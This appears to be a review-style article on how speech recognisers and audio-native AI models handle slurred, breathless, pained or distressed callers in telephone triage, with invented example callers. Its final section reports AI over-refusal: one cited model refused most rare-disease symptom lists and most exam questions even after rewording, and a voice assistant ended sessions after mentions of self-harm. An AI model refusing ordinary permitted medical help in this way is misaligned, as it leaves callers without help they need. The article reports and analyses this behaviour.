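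Aphasia impairs language itself, so someone with it may pronounce every word clearly but choose the wrong ones, get stuck for a word or misunderstand the question. Someone with dysarthria, by contrast, knows what they want to say and can often write it down. A stroke can cause either or both. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,164 stroke patients in and around Bergen, Norway. Dysarthria affected 39.5% of them and aphasia 33.0%, and about 16% had both. The other 44% had neither, so clear speech doesn't rule out a stroke.

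### Two callers who sound alike

Mrs Hall and Mr Iqbal are two more invented callers. Mrs Hall, 71, has had Parkinson's disease for nine years and is ringing about a rash. Her speech is slurred, as it was last year. Mr Iqbal, 66, is ringing because his arm feels heavy, and his speech began to slur an hour ago. A nurse who knows neither of them might hear little difference for the first few seconds. A system that treats all slurring as an emergency will send Mrs Hall an ambulance every time she rings, while one that treats it only as a transcription problem may leave Mr Iqbal at home with a stroke.

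The system can't determine from the sound of a single call whether the slurring is new, so it has to ask whether the caller normally speaks this way and, if not, when they last spoke normally. This is better than asking when the slurring started, because many people have a stroke in their sleep. In the Norwegian data, 23.9% of patients woke up with their symptoms. Stroke services therefore use the time a patient was "last known well". *Artificial intelligence to enhance prehospital stroke diagnosis and triage* (Wolcott and English, 2024) describes US recommendations to screen for stroke in patients who were well within the past 24 hours.

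If Mrs Hall's slurring came from an earlier stroke, it would be normal for her, but she would also be at higher risk of another one. If she says "I always talk like this", the system should still ask whether her speech is worse today and whether her face or arm has changed. A caller with aphasia may misunderstand the question, or say yes and mean no. Slurring can also cause the speech recogniser to transcribe the answer wrongly. If it drops the "not" from "I'm not always like this", the system will mistake a new stroke for old slurring. It would be safer to treat an unclear answer as a sign that the slurring may be new.

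### Eight services, eight speakers

In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood tested how well commercial software handles dysarthria by running 732 recorded utterances through eight services: four conventional speech recognisers and four audio-native models from OpenAI and Google. The recordings came from TORGO, a public collection of speech from people with cerebral palsy or ALS. None of the services were trained on the individual speakers.

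| Severity of dysarthria | Speakers | Word error rate, best service | Word error rate, worst service | Utterances transcribed perfectly, all services | Utterances with an error rate of 100% or more, all services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% | 87.2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% | 42.7% | 5.4% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% | 9.9% | 27.8% |

The leading services had error rates of about 1% to 2% on mild dysarthria, close to their rates on typical speech. On severe dysarthria, every service got more than half the words wrong, and the audio-native models did no better than the conventional recognisers, although they might have been expected to make more use of context. On moderate dysarthria, a recogniser tuned for medical vocabulary did slightly worse than the same company's standard version.

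The averages don't show how much the results for severely slurred speech varied. About one utterance in ten came out perfectly, and more than a quarter were completely lost. So even if a service checks the first sentence of a call and finds it correct, it can't assume that the next one will be.

The corpus is small, with only two speakers with mild dysarthria, two with moderate, and none whose dysarthria came from a stroke or Parkinson's disease. It was published in 2012, so some of the companies may have trained their software on it. The severity labels are rough, since the average error rate across the eight services was 49.3% for one "severe" speaker and 77.5% for another. The speakers wore head-mounted microphones in a laboratory, whereas a telephone line cuts off some of the high-pitched sound that distinguishes consonants.

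For triage, the most important gap is that Alsayegh and Masood left out every utterance of fewer than three words, including the "yes" or "no" a call-taker gets when asking whether slurring is new. The figures are a reasonable guide to how steeply accuracy falls with severity, but they don't give the error rate for any particular triage line. The companies have also released newer models since.

### Training on slurred speech

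Speech recognisers do badly on dysarthria partly because developers have had little dysarthric speech to train them on. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois with support from large technology companies, is collecting recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and stroke. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used about 415 hours of this speech from 524 people. Teams had to transcribe speakers and sentences that were not in the training data. The winning system had a word error rate of 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for an unmodified version of Whisper.

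People with Parkinson's disease recorded about three-quarters of that speech. Their dysarthria typically makes the voice quiet, flat and breathy, so training on it may not prepare a recogniser for the slurring caused by a recent stroke. The final test included too few stroke speakers for Zheng and colleagues to analyse them separately.

A second challenge, in 2026, has a better balance of conditions and also tests live transcription. The Speech Accessibility Project chose character error rate, the share of letters, rather than words, that are wrong, as the main measure, partly because it matches human judgement better. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) reports that an entry from the company Eloky had a character error rate of 7.81%, against 15.26% for the official baseline. Its word error rate of 11.69% was higher than the first challenge's 8.11%,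 but the two challenges used different speakers, so this doesn't mean that recognition has become worse. Live versions of the system were nearly as accurate and ran on ordinary processors with a delay of about a second, so they are more relevant to telephone calls.

Nguyen and colleagues also grouped 124 new speakers by how badly Whisper had transcribed them. Training on dysarthric speech improved results most for the hardest group, cutting the character error rate on new sentences from 51.9% to 30.6%, but nearly a third of the characters were still wrong. For the four stroke speakers in a separate panel, the rate fell from 20.6% to 8.6%, but the margin of error on the second figure runs from 3% to 17%.

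With speakers the system had never heard, the character error rate was 2.58% on sentences from the training data and 6.42% on new sentences, partly because the familiar sentences were often short commands. A test that reuses training sentences will therefore overstate how well a system understands a caller, who isn't reading from a list. A triage service might be able to benefit from training on sentences that callers often need, such as "I can't feel my arm", but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test that.

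Adapting a recogniser to one person can achieve far more. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) describes work with a German speaker whose dysarthria came from a viral disease of the brain. Unmodified Whisper added so many words that its word error rate on this person's reading was 128.4%. Training on 1.4 hours of the speaker's recordings cut the rate to 15.8%, and about 100 hours cut it to 9.7%. Everyday speech took more data. On utterances the speaker had made and corrected in a phone app, the rate was 38.0% after training on 1.4 hours of recordings and 16.1% after 22.5 hours. Recording exhausted the speaker and required long breaks, and Huber and colleagues doubt that the adapted model would work for anyone else.

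A quicker method is to give a model a few correctly transcribed examples of the caller's speech at the time of use. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Personalizer*, trained a version of Google's Gemini to learn from such examples. Five examples from the same speaker cut the average word error rate from 16.3% to 11.3%, while five from a different person raised it to 18.8%, so the model was adapting to the individual voice. For severe dysarthria, the rate was still 26.7% with 19 examples.

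Mrs Hall could benefit from either method if she recorded some speech in advance and the triage service could find it when she rang. Mr Iqbal couldn't, because his slurring began an hour ago and no one has recorded it. An old recording of his normal voice might help in another way, since the system could compare it with how he sounds today, but none of these studies tried that.

Giving the model the caller's diagnosis would be easier still, but it doesn't seem to improve transcription. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) gave ten audio-native models the speaker's diagnosis and clinicians' descriptions of the speech. In most cases accuracy stayed about the same or fell. The one apparent exception was a model that had been describing the audio instead of transcribing it until it received clearer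 instructions. In two models that the researchers examined more closely, a correct description was no better than a wrong one. Further training on dysarthric speech did help, cutting one model's word error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%. Mrs Hall's diagnosis would still be useful for deciding what her slurring means.

### What a transcript does to slurring

These studies measure how many words a recogniser gets right. They don't test whether transcription preserves slurring as evidence of a stroke, so the argument below is an inference from how transcription works and from recorded errors.

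Suppose Mr Iqbal slurs the words "My arm's gone heavy". If the recogniser gets every word right, the transcript looks the same as a healthy speaker's, so the language model that reads it receives one sign of stroke, the heavy arm, instead of two. This would apply to most of the mild utterances in Alsayegh and Masood's test. Transcripts can also lose hesitations. Zheng and colleagues found that Whisper tends to leave out disfluent passages, and their competition accepted transcripts with or without them, so a recogniser could drop the hesitations and still score well.

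The recogniser may instead write words that Mr Iqbal didn't say. Alsayegh and Masood give examples from speakers with severe dysarthria:

| What the speaker said | What the software wrote |
|---|---|
| The misguided souls have lost their way. | The soldiers have lost. |
| Usually minus several buttons. | Lygau mae sawl bacyns. |

The first transcript is fluent English with a different meaning, and a reader couldn't tell from it that the speaker was hard to understand. The second looks like Welsh. OpenAI's GPT-4o switched to another language on 38 of the 284 severe utterances. An instruction to transcribe in English reduced this to 11 at most, but the overall word error rate was still above 50%. Such an instruction removes an obvious warning sign without always recovering what the person said.

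A garbled transcript could at least alert the system that something is wrong. But a language model that sees only text can't tell whether the cause is a stroke, long-standing dysarthria, a strong accent or a television in the background. It might also mistake dysarthria for the confused language of aphasia. Mrs Hall and Mr Iqbal could both produce garbled transcripts, so the model couldn't tell them apart by the garbling alone.

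Training the recogniser on dysarthric speech makes a triage line usable for Mrs Hall but, if this reasoning is right, it also removes more of the evidence of Mr Iqbal's slurring from the transcript. The system should therefore keep a separate measure of how the speech sounded. Making the recogniser worse would only shut out people like Mrs Hall.

Audio-native models could supply such a measure. In *Beyond Intelligibility*, Wei, Long and colleagues (2026) trained four of them to rate features of dysarthria on the seven-point scale that speech therapists use. They measured agreement with the therapists by rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. With training, one model's correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.70 for blurred consonants and from about zero to 0.63 for inappropriate silences. An off-the-shelf model may therefore miss much of what a therapist would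 hear. Even a good rating shows only how slurred the speech is, so the system would still have to ask questions to help establish whether it was like that yesterday and whether the cause is a stroke or alcohol.

### Finding strokes in emergency calls

Iversen and colleagues examined how human operators in Bergen handled strokes and whether AI could help. Operators were the first to assess 831 of the 1,164 patients. The researchers called the handling optimal if the patient or a bystander made contact within 24 hours of the first symptoms and the operator sent an ambulance with the highest priority. This happened for 81% of the patients.

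Speech trouble, a category combining aphasia and dysarthria, was the only symptom associated with optimal handling. It was present in 65.2% of the patients with an optimal course and 48.1% of the rest. After adjustment for age, sex and other symptoms, the odds of an optimal course were 1.53 times as high with speech trouble as without it (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.26).

The result doesn't establish that operators hear slurring and act on it. The group without an optimal course includes people who rang after more than 24 hours, so speech trouble may have prompted families to ring sooner. Combining the two symptoms also makes it unclear whether operators responded to slurred sounds, wrong words or a relative's description. Patients with an optimal course also had more severe strokes, and the analysis didn't adjust for overall severity. Iversen and colleagues also cite a Finnish study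 in which operators easily overlooked speech trouble.

The AI system used two models to estimate the probability of stroke, one from a transcript of the call and the other from the patient's hospital history and prescriptions, and then combined their estimates. A version of Whisper trained on emergency calls produced the transcript. The researchers repeatedly trained the system on two-thirds of a set of 2,980 calls, 684 of which were about strokes, and tested it on the remaining third.

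Sensitivity was 81.0% according to the abstract but 80.6% in the results table, or 551 of the 684 strokes. Specificity was 79.6%. The positive predictive value was 54.1%, but strokes made up 23% of the test calls, a far higher share than an emergency line would receive. Wolcott and English put strokes at about 2% of ambulance dispatches. In 1,000 calls with 20 strokes, a system with this accuracy would catch about 16 and raise about 200 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of around 7%.

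Just over half of the stroke calls came from 2019 and the rest from 2022, while every call without a stroke came from 2022. The model could therefore have picked up differences between the two years that have nothing to do with stroke. It has also not yet been tried at another emergency centre.

The researchers also did not compare the AI with operators on the same calls. In earlier work, they had found that operators' sensitivity for stroke was 63.4% when judged by the codes operators entered, and 76.8% when judged by a broader method of identifying what operators suspected. The AI's advantage could therefore be large or very small, depending on which figure is used.

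Operators missed 14 strokes in calls made within four hours of the first symptoms. The system caught 9 of them using transcripts and health records, and 6 using transcripts alone. That suggests it can find some strokes that people miss, but with only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. Iversen and colleagues warn against reading much into the number. The system also correctly cleared 9 of 41 patients whom operators had wrongly suspected of having a stroke.

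In a larger Danish study, *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023) tested such a model on 344,030 calls to Copenhagen's medical helpline, 757 of them about strokes. The model caught 63.0% of the strokes, compared with 52.7% for the call-takers, and its positive predictive value was 24.9%, compared with 17.1%. To find out which words mattered, the researchers deleted one word at a time and measured how much the model's estimate changed.

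"Slurred speech", "difficulties speaking" and "suddenly" were among the 30 terms that raised the estimate most. The model had only the text, so it was responding to mentions of slurring rather than the sound of it. That supports the inference about transcripts, but it doesn't show how many strokes the model missed because nobody mentioned the patient's speech. The most influential word was "ambulance". Call-takers on this line rarely send one, so the word often showed that someone already suspected something serious. An automated line with no call-taker would lose that clue, and its accuracy might be lower than the Danish or Norwegian figures suggest.

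Bystanders make many of the calls about strokes. A wife who says "he's slurring and he was fine at lunch" describes the symptom and its onset, and she probably speaks clearly enough for the software to transcribe. A transcript-based system might therefore do well when she rings and badly when Mr Iqbal rings for himself. The Norwegian study can't test this because its records often didn't show who was calling.

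A bystander can also examine the patient. In *Recognition of stroke symptoms indicative of anterior circulation large-vessel occlusion*, a simulation with 48 members of the public and simulated patients, dispatchers used a fixed script to guide callers through a short examination and identified aphasia over the telephone with 88% to 99% accuracy. Real callers will be more frightened than volunteers, and a passer-by won't know how the patient normally speaks. But software could read out a similar script, asking the bystander to have the patient repeat a sentence and then to report whether it sounded normal. Someone who lives alone has no one to do this, so on those calls the system depends most on the sound of the patient's voice.

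## Whether AI hears breathlessness, pain and distress

Slurring is one of several signs that a nurse can detect only by hearing the patient. Rydell, Jakobsson and Stjernswärd (2025), in *Nurses’ experiences of text-based digital triage at primary healthcare centres in Sweden*, interviewed six nurses whose clinics handled some of their triage through written forms and messages. The nurses described losing their "clinical ear". On the phone, they could listen to a patient's breathing, coughing, pain and state of mind, and use these to interpret the words. On the forms, people with a blocked nose reported "breathing difficulties". One nurse booked a same-day emergency appointment after reading a patient's account of stomach pain, but the patient didn't reply until several days later. Six interviews can't show whether triage became less safe, but a system that works from transcripts lacks much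 the same information as these nurses did.

### Signs of illness and signs of fear

*CliniCAST* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of audio-native models based on descriptions of how 12 illnesses can change speech, drawn from textbooks, guidelines and research. In a severe asthma attack, people can't finish a sentence. Heart failure can cause breathlessness and a cough, especially when the patient lies down. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the patient may be confused and may reply late, in a slow, weak voice. Myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, can make the voice fade as the call goes on.

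Panic is a much less reliable sign, because it shows how upset the caller is, not how ill the patient is. *TRIDENT* compares two callers who sound equally distressed, one because the house is on fire and the other because of lost keys. Some callers in the French emergency calls used in *Multiscale Contextual Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition in Emergency Call Center Conversations* (2023) are relatives, neighbours or strangers rather than the patients themselves. Mr Robson's daughter might be shouting into the phone while he sits quietly beside her. A system that treated agitation as urgency could rank a drowsy patient with sepsis below a frightened one with a sprained wrist.

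Software has trouble identifying emotion in speech. Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2021), in *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition*, tested the same design on a standard research collection and on 440 real emergency conversations. *TRIDENT* gives its accuracy as 63% on the research collection and 45.6% on the real calls. The model is old, but the drop is a reason to distrust results from acted emotion.

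### Crying, shouting and gasping

Distress can make speech harder to transcribe even when it doesn't indicate severity. Three studies cover different kinds of altered speech. *BERSting at the Screams* (Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025) recorded 98 actors speaking and shouting nonsense phrases into smartphones at home, in seven emotions. *Investigation on the Robustness of Acoustic Foundation Models on Post Exercise Speech* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers on people reading at rest and people talking after exercise. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 107 people reading the same passage normally and in a whisper.

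| Altered speech | Recogniser | Word error rate, neutral or normal speech | Word error rate, altered speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful, acted | Whisper turbo | 22.3% | 34.1% |
| Sad, acted | Whisper turbo | 22.3% | 39.1% |
| Shouted, acted | Whisper turbo | 23.3% | 37.4% |
| After exercise | Whisper large-v3 | 21.3% | 22.6% |
| After exercise | HuBERT-Large | 11.5% | 19.9% |
| Whispered | GPT-Live-Transcribe | 1.3% | 2.1% |
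| Whispered | Zoom Scribe | 0.9% | 25.0% |

The actors often performed sadness as sobbing, so the second row is the closest to a crying caller. Because they used the same phrases for every emotion, the difference came from their voices, not their choice of words. The error rates are higher than they would be in an ordinary call, because phrases like "heavy undersea birthday pumpkins" give a recogniser no context and some of the phones were in a bag or behind a wall.

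The exercise results depend heavily on the recogniser. The comparison is also imperfect, because the resting recordings come from 11 people reading aloud, while the others come from 64 people and include free conversation. Whisper's error rate barely rose. Xue and colleagues suggest that models of its type smooth over broken timing. That would help Whisper get Mr Robson's words right, but it would also remove his pauses for breath.

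Errors on whispered speech sometimes arise before the audio reaches the recogniser. Many systems first run a speech detector to find the parts of the audio that contain a voice, and some discard the rest. When Mansoor and colleagues put such a detector in front of the recogniser Whisper, its error rate on one speaker's whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. With another recogniser, relaxing the detector's settings cut the share of missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%. Two commercial systems also cut the last few words off 4 of 16 whispered messages, with no sign in the text that words were missing.

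A very ill person's weak voice differs from a whisper, but a speech detector could plausibly mistake either for silence. Removing silence is one way to reduce invented text in transcripts, so a triage service that does this should test the method on faint voices.

There is little evidence from real patients. *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy* (2020) found a word error rate of 25% overall and 34% on sentences that clinicians had identified as being about harm. It doesn't establish that distress caused the difference, and current software would probably do better on both measures.

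### The same words with and without symptoms

Even a good transcript leaves out a wheeze, so Kim and colleagues tested whether audio-native models use such sounds. A language model wrote 25 short scripts for each of their 12 illnesses, without naming the illness. Speech synthesis software read each script in eight voices, split evenly between male and female and between young and old. Each voice read the script twice, once plainly and once with directions such as "wheezing", "wet cough" or "slurred". This produced 2,400 pairs of clips, with the same words in both clips of a pair. Fourteen models then rated each clip separately on the five-level Emergency Severity Index.

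| Model | More urgent with symptom sounds | No change | Less urgent with symptom sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 40.7% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.9% | 44.4% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5% | 51.2% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.6% | 62.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-Audio | 22.6% | 67.7% | 9.7% |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 16.5% | 73.4% | 10.1% |

Some of the smaller open models did much worse. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B gave the same rating in 98% of pairs, and Qwen2-Audio lowered the urgency four times as often as it raised it.

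A symptom is rarely a reason to lower the urgency, so the last column roughly shows how erratic the ratings are. If erratic changes raise the urgency as often as they lower it, the sounds themselves explain a rise in about 38% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 6% for GPT-Audio-Mini. The wording of the instructions also mattered. Kim and colleagues tested two rewordings with Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 50 clips. The model's answers on whether a clip contained severe distress matched those it gave under the original instructions 71% of the time for one rewording and 78% for the other.

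The main weakness of this test is that the clips have no correct urgency level. It measures whether a model responds to the sounds, but a response isn't always an improvement. For example, hoarseness from laryngitis is rarely an emergency, so rating it as more urgent could be a mistake. An unchanged rating is also hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro gave both clips the same level in 96% of the stroke pairs, which could mean that it ignored the slurring or had already rated the plain clip as urgent. The published results give only the direction of each change, so they don't show which.

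### "I'm fine"

Patients often play down their symptoms, as Mr Robson does when he says that the tightness isn't anything much. Kim and colleagues' second test imitates this. The software spoke 11 sentences meaning roughly "I'm fine" in the same eight voices, with the symptom sounds of each of the 12 illnesses, making 1,056 clips. The models had to label the words as consistent or inconsistent with the sound. Gemini 3 Flash reported a contradiction in 74.2% of clips, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.3%, GPT-Audio in 29.0% and GPT-Audio-Mini in 22.5%. The other models gave too many answers that weren't in the required format.

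The test included no control clips, in which someone says "I'm fine" and sounds fine. A program that always answered "contradiction" would therefore have scored 100%, and specificity cannot be calculated for any of the models. Gemini 3 Flash's score of 74.2% may show that it is good at detecting symptoms, or only that it reports contradictions readily. If it only reports contradictions readily, it would flag many healthy callers on a real triage line.

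The lack of controls matters less for the low scores, because a tendency to report contradictions can't explain a rate as low as 22.5%. It also can't explain the differences between illnesses, since the sentences and voices were the same for each. The five models together reported a contradiction in 97.7% of the whooping cough clips and 91.4% of the pneumonia clips, but in 50.0% for asthma, 33.4% for stroke and 19.8% for sepsis. They clearly responded to loud coughing but mostly missed the quieter signs.

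Part of that pattern may come from the instructions, which gave coughing, wheezing, laboured breathing, gasping and an inability to speak smoothly as examples of distress. The examples didn't include a slow or weak voice, which is how the sepsis clips conveyed illness. For Parkinson's disease, where the rate was 15.5%, "no contradiction" may well be the right answer, because Mrs Hall can sound the way she does and be fine.

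Kim and colleagues use the term text dominance for a model's tendency to follow the words when the words and the sound disagree. The model may detect the breathlessness but give it too little weight, or it may never extract it from the audio. *DEAF* (2026), a test from outside medicine, favours the first explanation, since changes in the sound often altered the models' answers even though they usually followed the words when the two conflicted. But *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) points out that if a model does no better than chance from sound alone, it has no cue for the words to override. CliniCAST doesn't test the sounds without meaningful words, so it can't distinguish the two faults. A developer would need to know which fault a model has, because better instructions might correct the weighting but couldn't supply a cue that the model never extracted.

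Synthetic speech adds further doubt about the CliniCAST figures, which could be too high or too low for real callers. Two lung specialists reviewed 300 clips and found the sounds audible and plausible, but some of the illnesses, such as stroke and Parkinson's disease, are outside their specialty. A synthetic voice with scripted coughs may be easier to interpret than a real patient. It may also be harder, since *ASR for Affective Speech* (2026) found that much of the synthetic emotional speech it examined expressed little clear emotion.

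### Real pain in neutral sentences

*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) avoided that problem by using recordings of people in real pain, and it tested newer models. The 51 speakers held a hand in water at 0 to 4°C, or in warm water for comparison, and rated their pain from 1 to 10. In some recordings they read neutral sentences aloud, and in others they spoke their rating. Seven audio-native models had to decide whether each speaker was in pain, defined as a rating of 4 or more.

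The models scored between 48.1% and 50.2% in balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing gives 50%) on the neutral sentences, and between 89.1% and 99.7% on the spoken ratings. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "no pain" to almost every neutral sentence, while OpenAI's gpt-realtime reported pain in 85.0% of the clips from people who weren't in pain. Twenty labelled examples from the same speaker made little difference.

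The recordings contain some evidence of pain, mostly in loudness, pitch and the balance of high and low frequencies. Li and colleagues trained a small program on the early processing stages of one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and it reached 74.1% accuracy on speakers outside its training data. Accuracy fell at later stages, where processing shifts towards the meaning of the words, so this model loses much of the evidence before it answers.

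The Gemini models seem to have a different fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro could identify which of two altered clips was higher in pitch (100% correct) or louder (96%), but could not identify which speaker was in pain. When Li and colleagues added written measurements of the voice to the audio, the model's accuracy at picking which of two clips from the same person expressed more pain rose from 52.4% to 82.2%. With the measurements alone, it reached 89.4%. The model could evidently reason about the cues when it received them as text.

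That benefit disappeared when the model had to judge a single recording. This is a serious limitation for triage, because a service that has never spoken to Mr Robson has no earlier recording for comparison. The study also had no human listeners judge pain, so it's unclear how well a nurse would have done. People who can calmly read out a sentence with a cold hand may not reveal much pain in their voices, and pain from a kidney stone would probably be easier to detect. Still, the study is better evidence than CliniCAST that current models can miss what is in a voice, because the pain and the speech were real.

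### When the voice changes the wrong decision

Using the voice has its own risks. In *MedVoiceBias*, Tam and Chen (2025) gave six models 170 written patient cases and asked whether each patient needed surgery. They then had cloned voices read the cases aloud in 36 versions. Twelve versions used speakers chosen for their age and sex, and the other 24 used four young speakers, each in six styles: happy, laughing, sad, confused, carefully enunciated and whispered. The table shows how often each model recommended surgery when it had to answer directly. It excludes the emotional versions.

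| Model | Original text | Transcript of the audio | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% | 19.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 14.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 21.2% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 97.6% | 14.8% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 11.2% | 5.3% | 20.6% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 53.9% | 26.5% | 88.8% |

Tam and Chen take GPT-4o-mini's drop from 26.5% to 5.3% as a sign that vocal cues strongly influence it. The comparison can't establish that, because switching from text to audio changes how a model processes the whole case, not just whether it has access to a voice. The transcripts also changed the answers, although they contain no voice and had only about 6% of the words wrong. With them, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B went from recommending surgery for nearly everyone to recommending it for about one patient in seven. These results mostly show that the models were unstable,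 and all six are well behind current models.

Comparing one voice with another is a fairer test of bias. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery in 85.3% of cases read by young voices and 73.5% of the same cases read by old ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 25.3% and 17.9%. When the models had to name a likely disease before deciding, the differences between male and female voices were no longer significant, but five of the six models still had a significant age gap. Some of that gap may come from audio quality, because the cloned old voices were slower and a speech recogniser got 8.9% of their words wrong, against 6.1% for the young voices.

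Emotion seemed to make little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended surgery in 27.0% to 29.7% of cases, whichever of the six styles the voice used. That looks like fairness until one checks whether the model could tell the styles apart. It named the right one 17.0% of the time, and guessing among six would give 16.7%. A model that can't distinguish sad from happy will treat them alike, just as a nurse with the sound turned off would. Only DeSTA2.5-Audio did clearly better than guessing, at 40.5%, and its recommendations did vary, from 84.7% for happy voices to 92.5% for sad ones. (GPT-4o-mini scored 0% on emotion, age and sex alike. Guessing would have done better, so it probably declined to answer or used the wrong format.)

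CliniCAST's reassuring results on age and sex have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that symptom sounds changed the ratings by much the same amount for young and old, male and female voices, but a model that ignored the sounds would also show no difference between groups. CliniCAST also didn't vary accent. *VIBE* (2026) did, using real speakers and tasks unrelated to medicine, and a speaker's accent significantly changed the answers of all eight models in at least one task.

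### Using the voice without judging the speaker

A triage model can detect Mr Robson's breathlessness only if it uses his voice, and that breathlessness may be the only sign that he is sicker than he says. But the model may then also respond to his age, sex or Sunderland accent. Kim and colleagues warn that making models more sensitive to sound could widen the differences between groups.

A developer can partly escape this dilemma by testing for both faults. If breathlessness is added to the same voice, the system should raise the urgency wherever a clinician would. The urgency should not change when a different voice says the same words with the same breathlessness. Age is a partial exception, since chest tightness is more worrying at 78 than at 20, but the system can ask Mr Robson his age rather than guess it from his voice.

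Training might help with the first fault. *SpeechMedAssist* (2026) inserted recorded coughs into synthetic consultations and removed any earlier mention of a cough, so that the model had to learn from the sound. Li and colleagues instead measured specific cues with separate software and passed them to the language model as text. The number of words per breath is a more defensible input than a general impression of the voice, because a nurse can check it and it reveals less about who the speaker is. But the measurement has to be accurate, and a detector in *Breathing and Semantic Pause Detection and Exertion-Level Classification in Post-Exercise Speech* (2025) was right about only 55% of breathing pauses, compared with 89% of pauses that came from the meaning of the sentence.

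A service could also let the sound of a voice raise the urgency but never lower it. Some human call-takers already follow a similar rule when they overrule their software. This rule would prevent the reversals that CliniCAST found in about one pair in ten, and would stop a calm voice from cancelling out a report of chest pain, but it would also increase over-triage. In *CBT-Audio* (2026), which used recordings of therapy sessions, models given only the transcript underestimated the distress of a patient close to tears, while models given the audio overestimated the distress of a calm patient.

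As with slurred speech, the system can reduce that problem by asking the caller whether a worrying sound is new. If Mr Robson says again that he is fine but keeps stopping for breath, the system should base its decision on his breathing.

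## When a safety refusal blocks a caller who needs help

A system that mishears a caller may rate the urgency wrongly or refuse to help at all. In a safety refusal, a model declines to answer because it judges the request or the situation unsafe. An over-refusal is a safety refusal of a harmless request that the model should have answered. No study seems to have measured how often either happens when people describe their symptoms aloud. The evidence comes from typed questions, spoken requests about other subjects, and a few tests in which refusals turned up by accident.

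### Why models refuse

General-purpose language models learn during training to decline requests that could lead to harm, and a company that builds a product on one may add its own restrictions. Ordinary health subjects can trigger refusals. A caller who mentions suicide may want help but use some of the same words as someone asking for a method. Someone in pain may ask the same question about a painkiller's maximum dose as someone planning an overdose. Naming a likely illness may look like practising medicine without a licence. Slurred speech may suggest that the caller is drunk and shouldn't receive instructions for anything dangerous.

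*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) describes the rules for ARC, a voice assistant for older adults. If a user talked about self-harm, ARC had to acknowledge the distress, make clear that it wasn't human, point the user to a crisis line or the emergency number, and end the session. For substance misuse, it had to withhold instructions, encourage the user to seek professional support, and change the subject.

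*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) compares this caution to defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests because the law punishes a missed diagnosis more than a wasted scan. If training penalises harmful answers heavily and refusals hardly at all, an unsure model does best by refusing. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't find that models with more safety training withheld more from patients, though with only five models it could hardly have detected such a pattern.

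### What a refusal sounds like

Suppose Mr Robson says he has taken one of his wife's heart tablets for the tightness in his chest, and asks whether he can still take his own. The replies below are invented.

| Type of reply | What he might hear |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." |
| Generic referral | "I can't give medical advice. Please see your doctor." |
| Comfort without an answer | "That sounds frightening. It's good that you've told someone." |
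| Empty reply | Silence |
| Escalation | "I'm putting you through to a nurse now. Please stay on the line." |

None of these replies answers his question, but the last one moves him towards care. The others leave him with a tight chest and possibly the impression that it can wait until he sees his doctor. A triage system may have good reason not to advise him about the tablets, but it can still escalate the call, which means passing the caller to a clinician, a dispatcher or emergency services.

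ARC's rule for self-harm falls somewhere in between. The user gets a number to call, but the session then ends, so nobody knows whether the user called. That may be acceptable for a companion device, but on a triage line, where the caller has already rung for help, it would be closer to a refusal.

Published refusal rates depend on which of these replies researchers count as refusals. *HealMed* (2026) counts only responses that explicitly decline and contain nothing useful. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also counts responses that look helpful but leave out the information the user asked for. Under the *HealMed* definition, "please see your doctor" might not count as a refusal.

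### Refusals of typed medical questions

*HealMed* put open-ended medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages and found very few refusals under its narrow definition of refusal. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions overall and 2.0% in Zulu, while the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that a more recent model, which Anthropic released in June 2026, behaved very differently. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams, whereas two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4%. It also refused to suggest diagnoses for 99.4% of 1,122 lists of symptoms from patients with rare diseases, while the other three models refused none. When the researchers reworded the request more neutrally, Fable 5 still refused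 about nine in ten of the lists it had refused.

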